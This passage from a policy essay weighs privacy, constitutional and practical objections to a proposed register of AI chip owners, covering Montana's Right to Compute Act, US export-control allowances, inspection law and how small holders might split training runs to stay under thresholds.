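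Alexander replies that Americans already accept far more intrusive records. Banks must identify their customers, and he notes that his own bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich. He adds that the Trump administration imposed customer checks on some chip sales in January 2026 and hardly anyone noticed. Those checks were part of a policy for selling chips to China, so they did not require an American to declare a server at home. People's tolerance of bank records is also a weak reason to create another kind of record.

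A better reply is that the government can record who owns chips without monitoring what people do with them. The measures below differ greatly in what they disclose.

| Measure | What officials would learn | What would stay private |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers keep their own records | The first buyer of a particular chip, when officials ask | Most people's total holdings |
| Owners file a register | How many chips each owner has, and where | What the chips do |
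| Chips confirm their location | The country or region | The exact building and the work |
| Owners declare large training runs | The size and purpose of those runs | Everyday use |
| Inspectors tap network traffic | Potentially every request and answer | Very little |

American gun law shows how the first measure can work. A 1986 statute forbids the federal government to set up a general register of firearms, so licensed dealers keep records of their own sales instead. When police recover a gun, federal agents trace its serial number from the manufacturer to the dealer to the first buyer. Chip sellers could keep similar records for tracing chips.

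Nobody adds up a buyer's purchases across dealers, so someone who bought 17 H100s from three dealers would cross the threshold without appearing on any list. After later private sales, the records would no longer show who owns the chips. Dealers could report only buyers who acquire several H100-equivalents within a year. This would exclude nearly all hobbyists, but a buyer who spread purchases over a longer period could still avoid notice.

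*One implementation of regulatory GPU restrictions*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would have regulators track who holds the chips but enforce the rules lightly for small owners. Regulators would probably not audit a company with 16 H100s unless they suspected it of exploiting a loophole. A company with 140,000 would get full attention.

### Leaks and new uses for old records

Any central list can leak. In June 2022, California's Department of Justice accidentally exposed the personal details, including home addresses, of about 192,000 people who had applied for concealed-carry permits. A leaked list of chip owners would help thieves and foreign spies choose which laboratories to break into.

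Governments can reduce this risk by collecting less. An authority checking whether a holding exceeds a threshold doesn't need the home address of everyone below it. It could store registered owners' names separately from locations and let only a few officials combine them. An international agreement makes this harder, because the draft by Scher and colleagues would have governments give chip locations and serial numbers to an agency that serves rival states.

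Officials may also find new uses for a register, as Alexander's own example shows. Oregon created a database of prescriptions for controlled medicines, mainly to help doctors and pharmacists, and required police to get a court order before seeing it. The Drug Enforcement Administration used its own subpoenas instead. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that federal law overrode Oregon's requirement, so federal investigators could get the records without a judge's approval.

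Tax collectors, immigration officers looking into a laboratory's foreign students, or lawyers in a patent dispute could seek to use a chip register. The best protection is for the law that creates the register to ban such uses. Congress has set a precedent with weapons registration. In 1968 the Supreme Court held that the government could not punish people for failing to register certain weapons if registering would have meant confessing to a crime. Congress then barred prosecutors from using the registrations as evidence of earlier or simultaneous offenses. A chip law could include the same rule, which would also encourage owners who had failed to register to do so late. However, a later Congress could repeal the rule, and the records would still exist.

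### Old server chips in home machines

Some readers of Alexander's essay worried more about their home servers than their laptops. Enthusiasts often buy discarded data-center hardware because it costs a fraction of its original price. If the rules cover every chip designed for data centers, this supply could disappear, because owners would need permission to resell and hobbyists could not take the chips home.

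A threshold based on total capacity handles this better than Plan A's distinction between types of chip. A hobbyist could own more than 100 V100s, like those in Sydney's cluster, without exceeding 16 H100-equivalents. A server with eight A100s, the generation after the V100, counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. A used server with eight H100s would reach only half the threshold, and few homes could easily power two such servers.

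One reader would accept controls only on machines too powerful to run from an ordinary 120-volt outlet. Owners could check whether they were exempt without calculating TPP. With current workstation cards, the rule would exempt a little under two H100-equivalents. But the exemption would grow as chips became more efficient, while better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for a dangerous model. Under Plan A's assumptions, a government could guarantee hobbyists a fixed share of a rising household supply of computing power, or hold the unmonitored total constant, but it probably could not do both for decades.

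### Limits that tighten over time

Opponents often predict that a modest register will lead to stricter controls, and some supporters do see a register as a first step. In October 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, sent comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls. The institute asked for a register of large collections of advanced chips in the United States and for a plan that would require "progressively more direct verification". Its request concerned large collections, so it doesn't show that the institute wants to inspect hobbyists.

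Alexander acknowledges that, with technical progress, models that now need city-sized data centers may one day need only "academic-grade hardware". A deal between distrustful governments would then fail, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. He writes that stopping this trend completely might require measures that look authoritarian. Plan A instead aims to finish the necessary safety research within a decade or two, before small machines become dangerous.

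That answers the objection if the research finishes on schedule. If it took longer, the government would have a list of chip owners and a growing reason to lower the threshold. A statute could protect owners better by setting a minimum threshold that only the legislature could reduce and ending the register on a set date unless lawmakers renewed it.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, suggested a way to delay strict measures until there is evidence for them. His proposal appears in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of the debate by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Both sides would agree in advance on triggers, such as unemployment above 25% or a catastrophic pandemic, and become more open to a slowdown if enough of them occurred. People who expect no such events could accept the agreement because they don't expect to have to change their position.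 Mowshowitz likes the idea in theory but doubts that anyone would honor the agreement, since AI developers have already passed many supposed red lines with little reaction.

A trigger written into law would be more reliable for a chip register than an informal understanding. The register's supporters may not accept the delay, because an authority that waits for a disaster before recording chips would have to find them during the emergency. A compromise would be to start recording sales now and begin inspections only after a trigger.

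### Controls built into the chip

Plan A would eventually let a government stop chips in data centers remotely, and it might require consumer chips that cannot train AI. Owners object that such controls would also interfere with lawful work. Graphics, scientific simulation and AI all involve multiplying large grids of numbers, so it is hard to design a chip that blocks forbidden calculations without also blocking permitted ones.

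NVIDIA has tried something similar. In 2021 it sold gaming cards that slowed down when they detected Ethereum mining, hoping to leave more cards for gamers. The company accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from one model, and by May 2022 miners had software that restored full speed on most of the others. Ethereum mining was a single, fixed calculation, whereas AI training takes many forms and changes every year, so detection software would probably miss some training and slow down some unrelated programs.

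Defenders of Plan A reply that designers could make the hardware bad at training. A chip with slow links to other chips and little memory can still render video games well. This approach avoids spying on the user's programs, and it is harder to undo than a driver setting. But the small memory would also hinder people who want to run trained models at home, because large models need a lot of memory. Limiting the links between chips would harm a hobbyist with one card less than limiting memory would.

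Checking a chip's location is a milder control, and US lawmakers have considered it seriously. TrendForce's *Trump’s AI Action Plan Launches* (2025), citing Reuters, reported that the White House had recommended location checks for advanced chips as part of its export controls but left the details unclear. Two months earlier, in May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton had introduced the Chip Security Act. As introduced, it would require export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location before they left the country, and sellers to report diverted chips.

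One method uses the time a message takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a server sends a query, the chip is within 200 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometers of the server. Measurements from several servers can narrow the area. This can show that a chip sold to Malaysia is probably in China, but not whether 24 chips are in one office or divided between two. The method would therefore be too imprecise to reveal much about a small American owner's address or to enforce a 16-chip threshold.

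NVIDIA objected strongly to built-in controls in August 2025. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's chips have no kill switches or backdoors and should not have them, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. This security argument is serious because a secret that can disable every chip would be an extremely valuable target, and a small owner would depend on someone else to protect it.

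NVIDIA also had a commercial reason to make the argument, because Chinese customers would be less inclined to buy chips that reported to the US government. Days earlier, Chinese regulators had summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip it had designed for China.

The argument is much stronger against remote shutdown than against location checks. In December 2025 NVIDIA confirmed that it had developed optional software for customers that can estimate which country a chip is operating in, partly from communication delays. The company evidently thinks it can offer a location check without a backdoor, at least if the owner controls it. A mandatory version would have to resist removal by the owner, which would increase the risk to lawful users.

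The Cotton bill, as introduced, targets exports and would place no new duty on an American who keeps a server at home. But manufacturers prefer to make one version of a chip, so features required for foreign buyers could also end up in domestic machines.

### Monitoring what people ask AI to do

The most serious privacy objection to Plan A is that it could expose what people use AI for. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) notes that the plan would route almost all AI computing through places where inspectors could read the traffic from taps on optical cables. If people come to use AI for business, engineering and politics, a government with those taps could see nearly everything that matters.

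Plan A includes "zero data retention", under which companies would not store consumers' requests. According to the critic, the plan would allow at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide to run with this protection, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic version, and 100 billion with none. At those limits, full protection would cover about 0.0001% of the total and the weaker version about 0.1%. The critic adds that the plan has elaborate ways to stop governments from leaving the deal but few ways to make them respect privacy.

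One of Plan A's authors replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing had this protection, and even without its ban on new open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run). The author also argued that monitoring would be worse if a few companies raced to superintelligence in secret. Another commenter was not persuaded, reasoning that governments and companies able to carry out Plan A would have every reason to do so without the privacy rules.

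Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, raised a related concern that the verification system is designed to catch countries that break the deal, not officials who abuse it. The AI Futures Project answered in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026) that the US government can already see what happens in data centers if it wants to, and can pressure companies through emergency powers and export controls. The taps would let the public and other countries see some of what the government can see now.

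This answer has some force for the largest companies, but it is much weaker for a university department or a small firm, whose servers officials do not routinely see. Compulsory relocation would subject their private machines to monitoring. Alexander notes that AI companies already watch their users. OpenAI staff debated whether to alert police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. But such monitoring gives people who care about privacy a reason to own hardware, and a register that led to relocation would take that option away.

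The futurist Ramez Naam wrote that Plan A's proposals violate "at minimum the spirit" of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepted that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarian rule. Mowshowitz replied that Naam was comparing the plan with a world in which AI turns out to be safe without major restrictions. Mowshowitz thinks someone who expects that world should reject Plan A, while someone who expects superintelligence soon needs to name a better alternative. Whether to accept the plan as a whole depends mainly on which expectation is right, but even a person who shares Mowshowitz's fears can still ask whether monitoring a cluster of 16 chips reduces the danger enough to justify the intrusion.

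### Montana's Right to Compute Act

Montana has written some of these objections into law. Governor Greg Gianforte signed the Right to Compute Act on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, published by the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, describes Montana as the first jurisdiction in the world to enact such a right.

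The central provision of Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) covers government actions that infringe people's rights to property and free expression by restricting their ability to privately own or use computational resources for lawful purposes. Such restrictions must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". American courts apply a similar test, called strict scrutiny, to laws that burden fundamental rights, and many laws fail it.

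The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) has broad definitions. Computational resources include hardware, software, algorithms and networks, so a gaming card has the same protection as a data center. A compelling interest is one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that the government cannot achieve by less restrictive means. The act's examples include fraud, harmful deepfakes and nuisances from data centers, but the list is not exhaustive, so a court could accept the prevention of an AI catastrophe as a compelling interest.

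If Montana itself created a register for owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents, the state would first argue that the register restricts nothing, because owners could keep their chips and run whatever they like after filing a form. The act applies to measures that restrict the "common or intended use" of computers, so this argument might well succeed for a simple register with modest penalties. The argument would fail if owners also had to move their machines or get approval for training runs.

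The state might then argue that unapproved training was no longer a "lawful" purpose. A court would probably be wary of that reading, since it would let the government avoid the act's limits by first outlawing whatever it wanted to restrict.

Under the full test, the state would struggle to show that a threshold of 16 was demonstrably necessary, since even its drafters accept that the scale at which training becomes dangerous is unknown. The threshold would also cover render farms and clusters that mostly run finished models. An owner could propose less restrictive rules, such as a threshold of 64 or a register without inspections.

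A rule in Montana alone would also do little to prevent the danger, because a developer could train the same model across the border in Idaho. The state would therefore struggle to show that the rule was necessary. A national or international register would not have this weakness.

Lawmakers in two other states considered similar protections in 2025, through a constitutional amendment in New Hampshire and a bill in Ohio. A constitutional amendment would bind the legislature directly, whereas Montana's act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature could amend it or pass a register law that expressly overrides it. The act states that the right follows from the property and free-speech clauses of the state constitution, but only the courts can decide whether that is correct.

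### Federal statutes and treaties

Montana's act would not stop a national register. It applies to the state and its counties, towns and other local bodies, and it includes a clause stating that it does not preempt federal law. Even without that clause, the US Constitution makes valid federal statutes and treaties superior to state law, as Oregon found with its prescription database. Putting the right in New Hampshire's constitution would not change this.

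In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not order local sheriffs to run background checks on handgun buyers. Montana could likewise decline to use its police or inspectors for a federal chip register. The federal government would then have to send its own, which might matter most for small clusters because they are numerous and hard to find.

A treaty could also reach local owners, but Congress would have to say so clearly. In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), the Supreme Court upheld, over a state's objection, a law that carried out a treaty on migratory birds. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), it refused to apply the law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention to a woman who had put irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle and mailbox, because Congress had not clearly stated that the law covered such local crimes. Courts could read a chip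 statute just as narrowly if it left coverage of small owners to an annex or a technical body.

### Inspections and the Fourth Amendment

The law protects small owners more against inspections than against registers. Governments require many reports from businesses, and courts usually allow this if the information is relevant and the demand is reasonable. But in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal safety inspectors needed a warrant to search an Idaho plumbing and electrical business whose owner had turned them away. A judge could approve the visit without evidence of a violation if it followed a neutral plan, such as inspecting a random sample of firms.

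Courts make an exception for closely regulated industries, which have such a long history of government supervision that owners cannot expect much privacy. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the court said it had recognized only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and automobile junkyards. It declined to add hotels, and held that hotel owners must have a chance to get a neutral decision-maker to review a demand for their guest lists before police can punish them for refusing it. Owning a few AI servers has much less history of regulation than running a hotel, so a small firm would have a good argument that inspectors need its consent, a warrant or some prior review.

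A yearly inspection of a small firm could fit these rules. The continuous on-site verification in the draft by Scher and colleagues would be harder to justify, because a warrant normally authorizes a particular search. The U.S. law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention requires officials to get a warrant if a site's owner refuses an inspection. A chip treaty could follow that example, but its drafters would have to accept that a judge might delay or deny an inspection.

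Homes have the strongest protection. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), federal agents used a thermal camera from the street to detect a marijuana grower's lamps. The Supreme Court ruled that this was a search and needed a warrant. Using a thermal camera to find a basement full of graphics cards would raise the same issue.

The law on electricity records is less certain. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that a public utility in Naperville, Illinois, conducted a search when it recorded each home's power use every 15 minutes, because the data could reveal what people did at home. The court found the search reasonable because the utility was running its grid, not looking for crimes. If an AI inspector collected the same readings to find hidden servers, the purpose would be enforcement, and the government could no longer rely on that part of the court's reasoning.

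### Compensation under the Takings Clause

The economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argued against making "big sacrifices of property rights" for Plan A without a very clear picture of the risks and the solutions. The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause would require the government to pay for some but not all of these sacrifices.

A register alone would almost certainly not qualify, since the owner keeps the chips and can use them, but a forced purchase would. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about farmers who had to hand over part of their raisin crop, the Supreme Court confirmed that the clause protects movable goods as well as land.

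Compulsory relocation falls between these cases. The owner would still own the server and could use it remotely, so the government would call the rule a regulation. Courts would then normally weigh the owner's financial loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when buying, and the character of the rule. A laboratory that used its chips to control instruments might lose most of the chips' value, so it would have a better claim than a cloud company, which might lose little. An owner could also argue that the government had physically taken control of the server, particularly if officials could switch it off or held the keys to the building.

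Restrictions on resale would be harder to challenge. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed the government to ban the sale of artifacts made with eagle feathers without compensating their owners, who could still keep, display or give them away. An owner who had counted on selling a server after three years might likewise receive no compensation.

Compensation would normally be the property's market value when the government took it, not its purchase price. If a $450,000 server loses its value evenly over four years, its owner would receive about $225,000 after two. The payment usually does not cover lost business or the cost of rewriting software for rented machines. Suing would probably also be expensive for small firms. A statute that set a price schedule and provided automatic payment of moving costs would help them more than a constitutional claim that might take years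 to resolve.

The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets, which may include code and data, can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses them after promising confidentiality. A startup that had to show its training code to foreign inspectors might have such a claim if the code reached a competitor. But the court also held that a company had no such claim for secrets it submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. The startup's claim might therefore depend on the confidentiality terms in the chip statute when it handed over the code.

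## Exemptions for small holders: the 1,700-chip allowance in US export rules

In January 2025 the United States adopted an exemption for small buyers of AI chips, though it applied to exports rather than a domestic register. A rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, would have required a license to ship advanced AI chips to any country, while letting most foreign buyers receive a limited quantity each year without one. The government abandoned the rule four months later, before enforcing any of it, so the allowance's detailed design was never tested in practice.

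### What the allowance permitted

BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) named the exemption License Exception Low Processing Performance. A buyer could receive chips with a combined Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 26,900,000 in a calendar year:

26,900,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 1,700 H100s

The 1,700-chip allowance is 106 times the threshold in the draft by Scher and colleagues. Buyers in China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could not use it, and neither could companies whose parent was based there. Buyers in 18 close partner countries had a much broader exemption. The allowance mattered most to buyers in the remaining countries, such as India, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland. BIS capped each of these countries at 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, through 2027, but orders within the allowance did not count toward the cap.

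According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders were small enough to qualify, especially those from universities, medical institutions and research organizations. The allowance even loosened the rules in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, where buyers had previously needed a license for any quantity. It would not have covered every academic project, since the 10,000 H100s that the Swiss researcher expected a national program to provide would have used up almost six years of the allowance.

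The allowance required little paperwork. Before the first shipment, the buyer signed a statement promising not to pass the chips to prohibited users and certifying that it had not used up its allowance for the year. The seller sent BIS a copy within 30 days of the shipment. The seller also had to notify BIS in advance of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP, or about 202 H100s, and the buyer had to email when it reached the annual limit. A laboratory that bought one eight-chip server would have signed a single form, without having to undergo an inspection or file quarterly updates.

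Two restrictions could have troubled small buyers more than the form. The exception did not authorize a buyer to transfer the chips to someone else in the same country, so a university could not have relied on it to sell an old server. According to *New BIS License Type C75*, a notice to exporters, the exception also did not cover sales through distributors. A laboratory that normally ordered its servers from a local reseller would have had to find another supplier or apply for a license.

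### Why the limit was so much higher than 16

The exporters' notice describes the permitted quantities as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". The Diffusion Rule put the frontier at 10²⁶ FLOP, according to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 1,700 H100s would take about 1.9 years to complete a training run of that size, and 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the ceiling in their draft.

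A small holder at either limit would therefore need about the same amount of time to complete the training run that the limit is meant to prevent. The export allowance is a hundred times higher because it is aimed at a training run a hundred times larger. Someone who accepts the draft's ceiling could not adopt the export allowance as an exemption, since 1,700 H100s reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a week.

The allowance also limited annual purchases, whereas a register limits or records what people hold. It renewed every January, so a buyer who used all of it for three years would have owned 5,100 H100s, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under eight months. A domestic exemption would have to apply to all the chips a buyer holds, including those bought in earlier years.

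Because the allowance was fixed, it covered fewer chips as they improved. CSIS calculates that 1,700 H100s were equivalent to 742 B200s, 449 GB300s (a later NVIDIA product) or about 217 typical chips of 2027.

### Predicted and observed evasion

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) called the allowance a loophole in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. They thought many smugglers might already be shipping chips in small quantities and could continue, "albeit with more of a paper trail". Huawei, the Chinese technology company, had used a complicated web of shell companies to obtain chips and chipmaking tools, and Patel, Nishball and Xie expected the US government to be unable to stop the same tactic under the allowance.

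Ten front companies, each using the full 1,700-chip allowance, could have bought 17,000 H100s in a year, enough to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten weeks. Thirty buyers at the limit could have matched a country's three-year cap in a single year.

BIS had tried to prevent this by counting purchases across all sellers by ultimate parent, the entity at the top of a corporate group, so ten subsidiaries of one company would have shared one allowance. But a seller could see only its own sales and had to rely on the buyer's statement for the rest. Exporters also had to put a special code on their customs filings, so officials could have added up the shipments to each named buyer. They would still have needed other evidence to show that two buyers with different names had the same owner.

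Patel and colleagues also describe evasion from before the allowance existed. Traders bought restricted NVIDIA chips in countries where sales were unrestricted and shipped them on to China, where several cloud services offered H100s. These cases show that smugglers can move AI chips through third countries, but not how many would have used the allowance.

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which states that it "has never been enforced". Because the allowance was never tested in practice, the lack of known abuse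 is not evidence that it was safe, and the warnings about front companies remain predictions.

### Size tiers in the drafts and rules of 2026

In March 2026, Alper and Nellis's *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports* (Reuters) described a draft that would have treated small buyers less generously. Under the draft, installations of fewer than 1,000 chips could need a license, and could qualify for an exemption only if the exporter monitored the chips and the buyer used software that prevented them from being linked into a cluster. Foreign companies that wanted up to 100,000 chips might need assurances from their government, and installations near 200,000 could face on-site inspections, according to TrendForce.

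The software condition would address splitting directly, but it would burden universities heavily, because researchers buy clusters so that the chips can work together. A laboratory could still use unlinked chips for many small jobs, such as running trained models, but not for the larger training runs that justify an expensive network.

The Commerce Department denied that it was reviving the Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous". According to Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules*, some of the rumored provisions would be even more burdensome.

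The rule that BIS issued in November instead focuses on data centers abroad that rent computing power to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Until then, export controls had not barred such remote access, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will supply those companies with more than 12 million TPP, or about 758 H100s.

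A rule against splitting chips across sites to stay under this threshold is already in force. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The draft by Scher and colleagues has a broader test, under which a fast enough connection can be enough for sites to be counted together. The two Austrian sites of DHinfra.at would probably be counted separately under the BIS definition until they began to share jobs.

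In an alert published the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to consider whether to separate the machines that serve Chinese customers from the rest. BIS may want that separation, but a domestic rule that counted linked sites together would give universities the same reason to keep their machines apart.

The November rule also requires a license for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. US-headquartered companies are exempt if the exporter files certain reports. The rule's summary includes no minimum quantity, so a Brazilian university that could have bought 1,700 H100s under the old allowance may now need a license for one server.

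### Designs for a domestic register

Within two years, American officials tried exemptions based on quantity, owner, use and chip type. A domestic register could use any of these, or it could include every owner and simplify the reporting. The table compares seven designs.

| Design | Who is relieved | What the authority would not learn | New incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt holdings below a set quantity | Hobbyists, small laboratories and firms | Who owns chips below the line | Stop just below the line or split |
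| Exempt a type of owner, such as universities | Every campus, including the largest | The size and location of academic clusters | Place a company's machines at a friendly university |
| Exempt a use, such as rendering | Render farms | Whether an exempt machine has changed jobs | Describe training as something else |
| Exempt a chip type, such as gaming cards | Hobbyists, studios and former miners | Large clusters of exempt cards | Buy exempt cards in bulk |
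| Sellers report instead of owners | Nearly all owners | Private resales, moves and older purchases | Buy used chips or use several sellers |
| One registration per university | Professors and departments | Which group controls each machine | Put an outside partner's machines on the university's books |
| Short declarations for a middle tier | Owners somewhat above the line | Changes between declarations | Stay inside the tier |

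The exemptions would affect the five holdings described earlier in different ways. The first option raises the threshold from 16 to 48 H100-equivalents. The others keep it at 16, and each exempts either universities, rendering, or gaming and workstation cards.

| Holding | H100-equivalents | Threshold of 48 | Universities exempt | Rendering exempt | Gaming and workstation cards exempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
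| Startup with eight B200s | 18.2 | Exempt | Registers | Registers | Registers |
| Memphis, iTiger | 33 | Exempt | Exempt | Registers | Exempt |
| Render farm with 40 RTX 5090s | 16.9 | Exempt | Registers | Exempt | Exempt |
| Comma.ai | 103 to 200 | Registers | Registers | Registers | Exempt |
| Stanford, Marlowe | 248 | Registers | Exempt | Registers | Registers |

Only the higher quantity threshold exempts all three small owners while keeping both large clusters on the register. The drawback is that an unregistered cluster could then reach 10²⁴ FLOP in eight months, using 48 H100s, instead of two years. The other exemptions help some small owners, but each either doesn't cover the startup or exempts a cluster far larger than the startup's.

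Regulators can exempt universities from some rules and still keep track of their chips. BIS does not require American companies in the five countries to get a license, but it still wants reports on what they receive. A domestic law could likewise require universities to register while letting them keep their machines on campus. For a small firm, relocation made up more than 80% of the estimated cost, so an exemption from relocation alone would remove most of the burden and lose very little information.

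An exemption based on use is harder to check. BIS left out commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, because it thinks they do not pose the same threat to national security. But the same chips can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day. To confirm the exempt use, an authority would have to examine the computing jobs the owner runs, which could be more intrusive than registration. This kind of exemption suits a managed render farm that runs a few known programs much better than it suits a university.

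An exemption by chip type gives manufacturers a reason to design around it, as NVIDIA did with the RTX 4090 D and DJI with its 249-gram drone. Patel and colleagues report that NVIDIA, AMD and Intel had legally shipped more than a million AI chips made for China that stayed just within the export limits. In January 2026, BIS added memory speed to one of its tests when it began considering applications for sales to China case by case for chips with both a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Using two measurements makes the test harder to design around, but also makes it harder for a small owner to work out which chips count.

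Reporting by sellers would spare owners nearly all the compliance work. The Diffusion Rule required advance notice of shipments equal to about 12% of the annual limit. The same share of a 16-chip threshold would be about two H100-equivalents, so sellers would report every eight-chip H100 server and any order of five RTX 5090s. Most gamers would not appear in the reports. But the authority would have no record of chips sold before the law took effect, and its list would become outdated as owners resold chips privately, as happens with gun dealers' records.

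One registration per university would reduce the number of forms but could bring more institutions under the rule. If six departments each own four H100s in different buildings, none is near the threshold, but the university owns 24. A law could avoid this by counting only machines that share a network or a building, or by giving universities a higher limit in exchange for reporting all their chips together.

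A middle tier could run from 16 to 48 H100-equivalents. Owners in this tier would file a short declaration and confirm it once a year, with no relocation, transfer notices or routine inspections. For a startup with one B200 server, the first declaration would cost $120 to $3,320 on the earlier estimates, compared with $900 to $14,360 for full paperwork and inspections. Each yearly confirmation would cost about $45 to $360.

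An annual declaration can be a year out of date. An owner could file for 20 chips in January, expand to 160 in February and finish a prohibited run before the next filing. The tier would therefore also need to require owners to notify the authority promptly if they grow beyond 48 chips. Most small owners would never have to do so.

### Ten owners with 16 chips each

Suppose ten owners each hold 16 H100s, exactly the most that the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves unregulated. If a national law counted each owner separately, none would have to register. If they trained one model together, they would have 160 chips:

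days to 10²⁴ FLOP = 10²⁴ ÷ (160 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400) ≈ 73

| Arrangement | Days to 10²² FLOP | Days to 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One owner, 16 H100s | 7.3 | 731 |
| Ten linked owners, no loss of efficiency | 0.7 | 73 |
| Ten linked owners, half efficiency | 1.5 | 146 |

Even at half efficiency, splitting the run across ten holdings would cut its length from two years to less than five months. The chips would cost about $5 million at 2025 prices, the same as a single cluster of 160. Under the draft, the ten holdings would count as one cluster because they work together, so the run would still be illegal. The violation would be hard to detect, because an inspector who visited any one owner would find a permitted number of chips.

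Distance matters because chips in ordinary training exchange results after every step, which requires a very fast network. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets each site work alone for hundreds of steps before exchanging results. With eight groups of chips, it matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

In late 2024, the startup Prime Intellect tested this approach over the open internet by organizing the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Training it on a trillion tokens (pieces of text) took about 6 × 10²² FLOP. At its peak, the project used 14 servers on three continents, each with eight H100s, for a total of 112 chips. Each server was half the size of the draft's threshold. With servers on three continents, the chips spent about 83% as much time computing as they would have without the long-distance exchanges.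 With all the servers in the United States, the figure was about 96%.

At 83% efficiency, the ten owners would need 88 days. This estimate keeps the drafters' figure for each chip's speed, which is its full advertised 16-bit speed. Patel and colleagues put the highest speed an H100 can sustain at more than 25% below its advertised 8-bit figure. If the same is true in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would take at least 97 days before any losses from distance. INTELLECT-1 achieved about 36% of the 16-bit peak while training across continents. At that rate, the ten owners would need about 200 days. That is longer than either estimate in the table, but a single owner training in 16-bit would also take longer.

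Later projects have been larger. Participants trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens and released it in 2026. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that comes to 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly half the draft's ceiling.

Memory limits would not prevent the ten-owner run either. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a site with 16 H100s and 1,280 gigabytes of memory could hold a model of at most 80 billion parameters, and fewer in practice because the calculations also need memory. A model with 40 billion parameters would fit, and the owners could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by training it on more text.

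A run across ten sites is therefore technically realistic for a skilled team, but it is less certain that anyone could keep it secret. Both projects recruited participants in public and published their results, while a secret project would have to find ten trustworthy owners, any of whom could report the others. At the same speed, reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 73 days would take 1,000 owners with 16 H100s each, and keeping that many people quiet would be far harder than connecting their machines.

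Splitting is thus a bigger problem for a register built around 10²⁴ FLOP than for one meant to prevent frontier runs. A government that considered only the larger runs dangerous could exempt small owners with much less concern about what ten of them might do together.

### Remedies and the burdens they bring back

The simplest remedy is to add up holdings by common owner, as BIS did with ultimate parents. This would stop one company from placing 16 chips in each of ten subsidiaries. For a small firm with no affiliates, it would add one question to a form. It could be confusing for others, because startups that belong to the same investment fund may not know how many chips the others own, and a state university system could count as one owner even if its campuses buy and run their computers independently.

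The government would also have trouble checking the answers. The US register of company owners could have helped, but it now exempts 99.9% of companies. Counting machines by common ownership would also miss ten unrelated people who agree to cooperate. To cover them, the law would have to count machines by joint use as well as by ownership, as the BIS rule on linked data centers does, and that can include legitimate academic partnerships.

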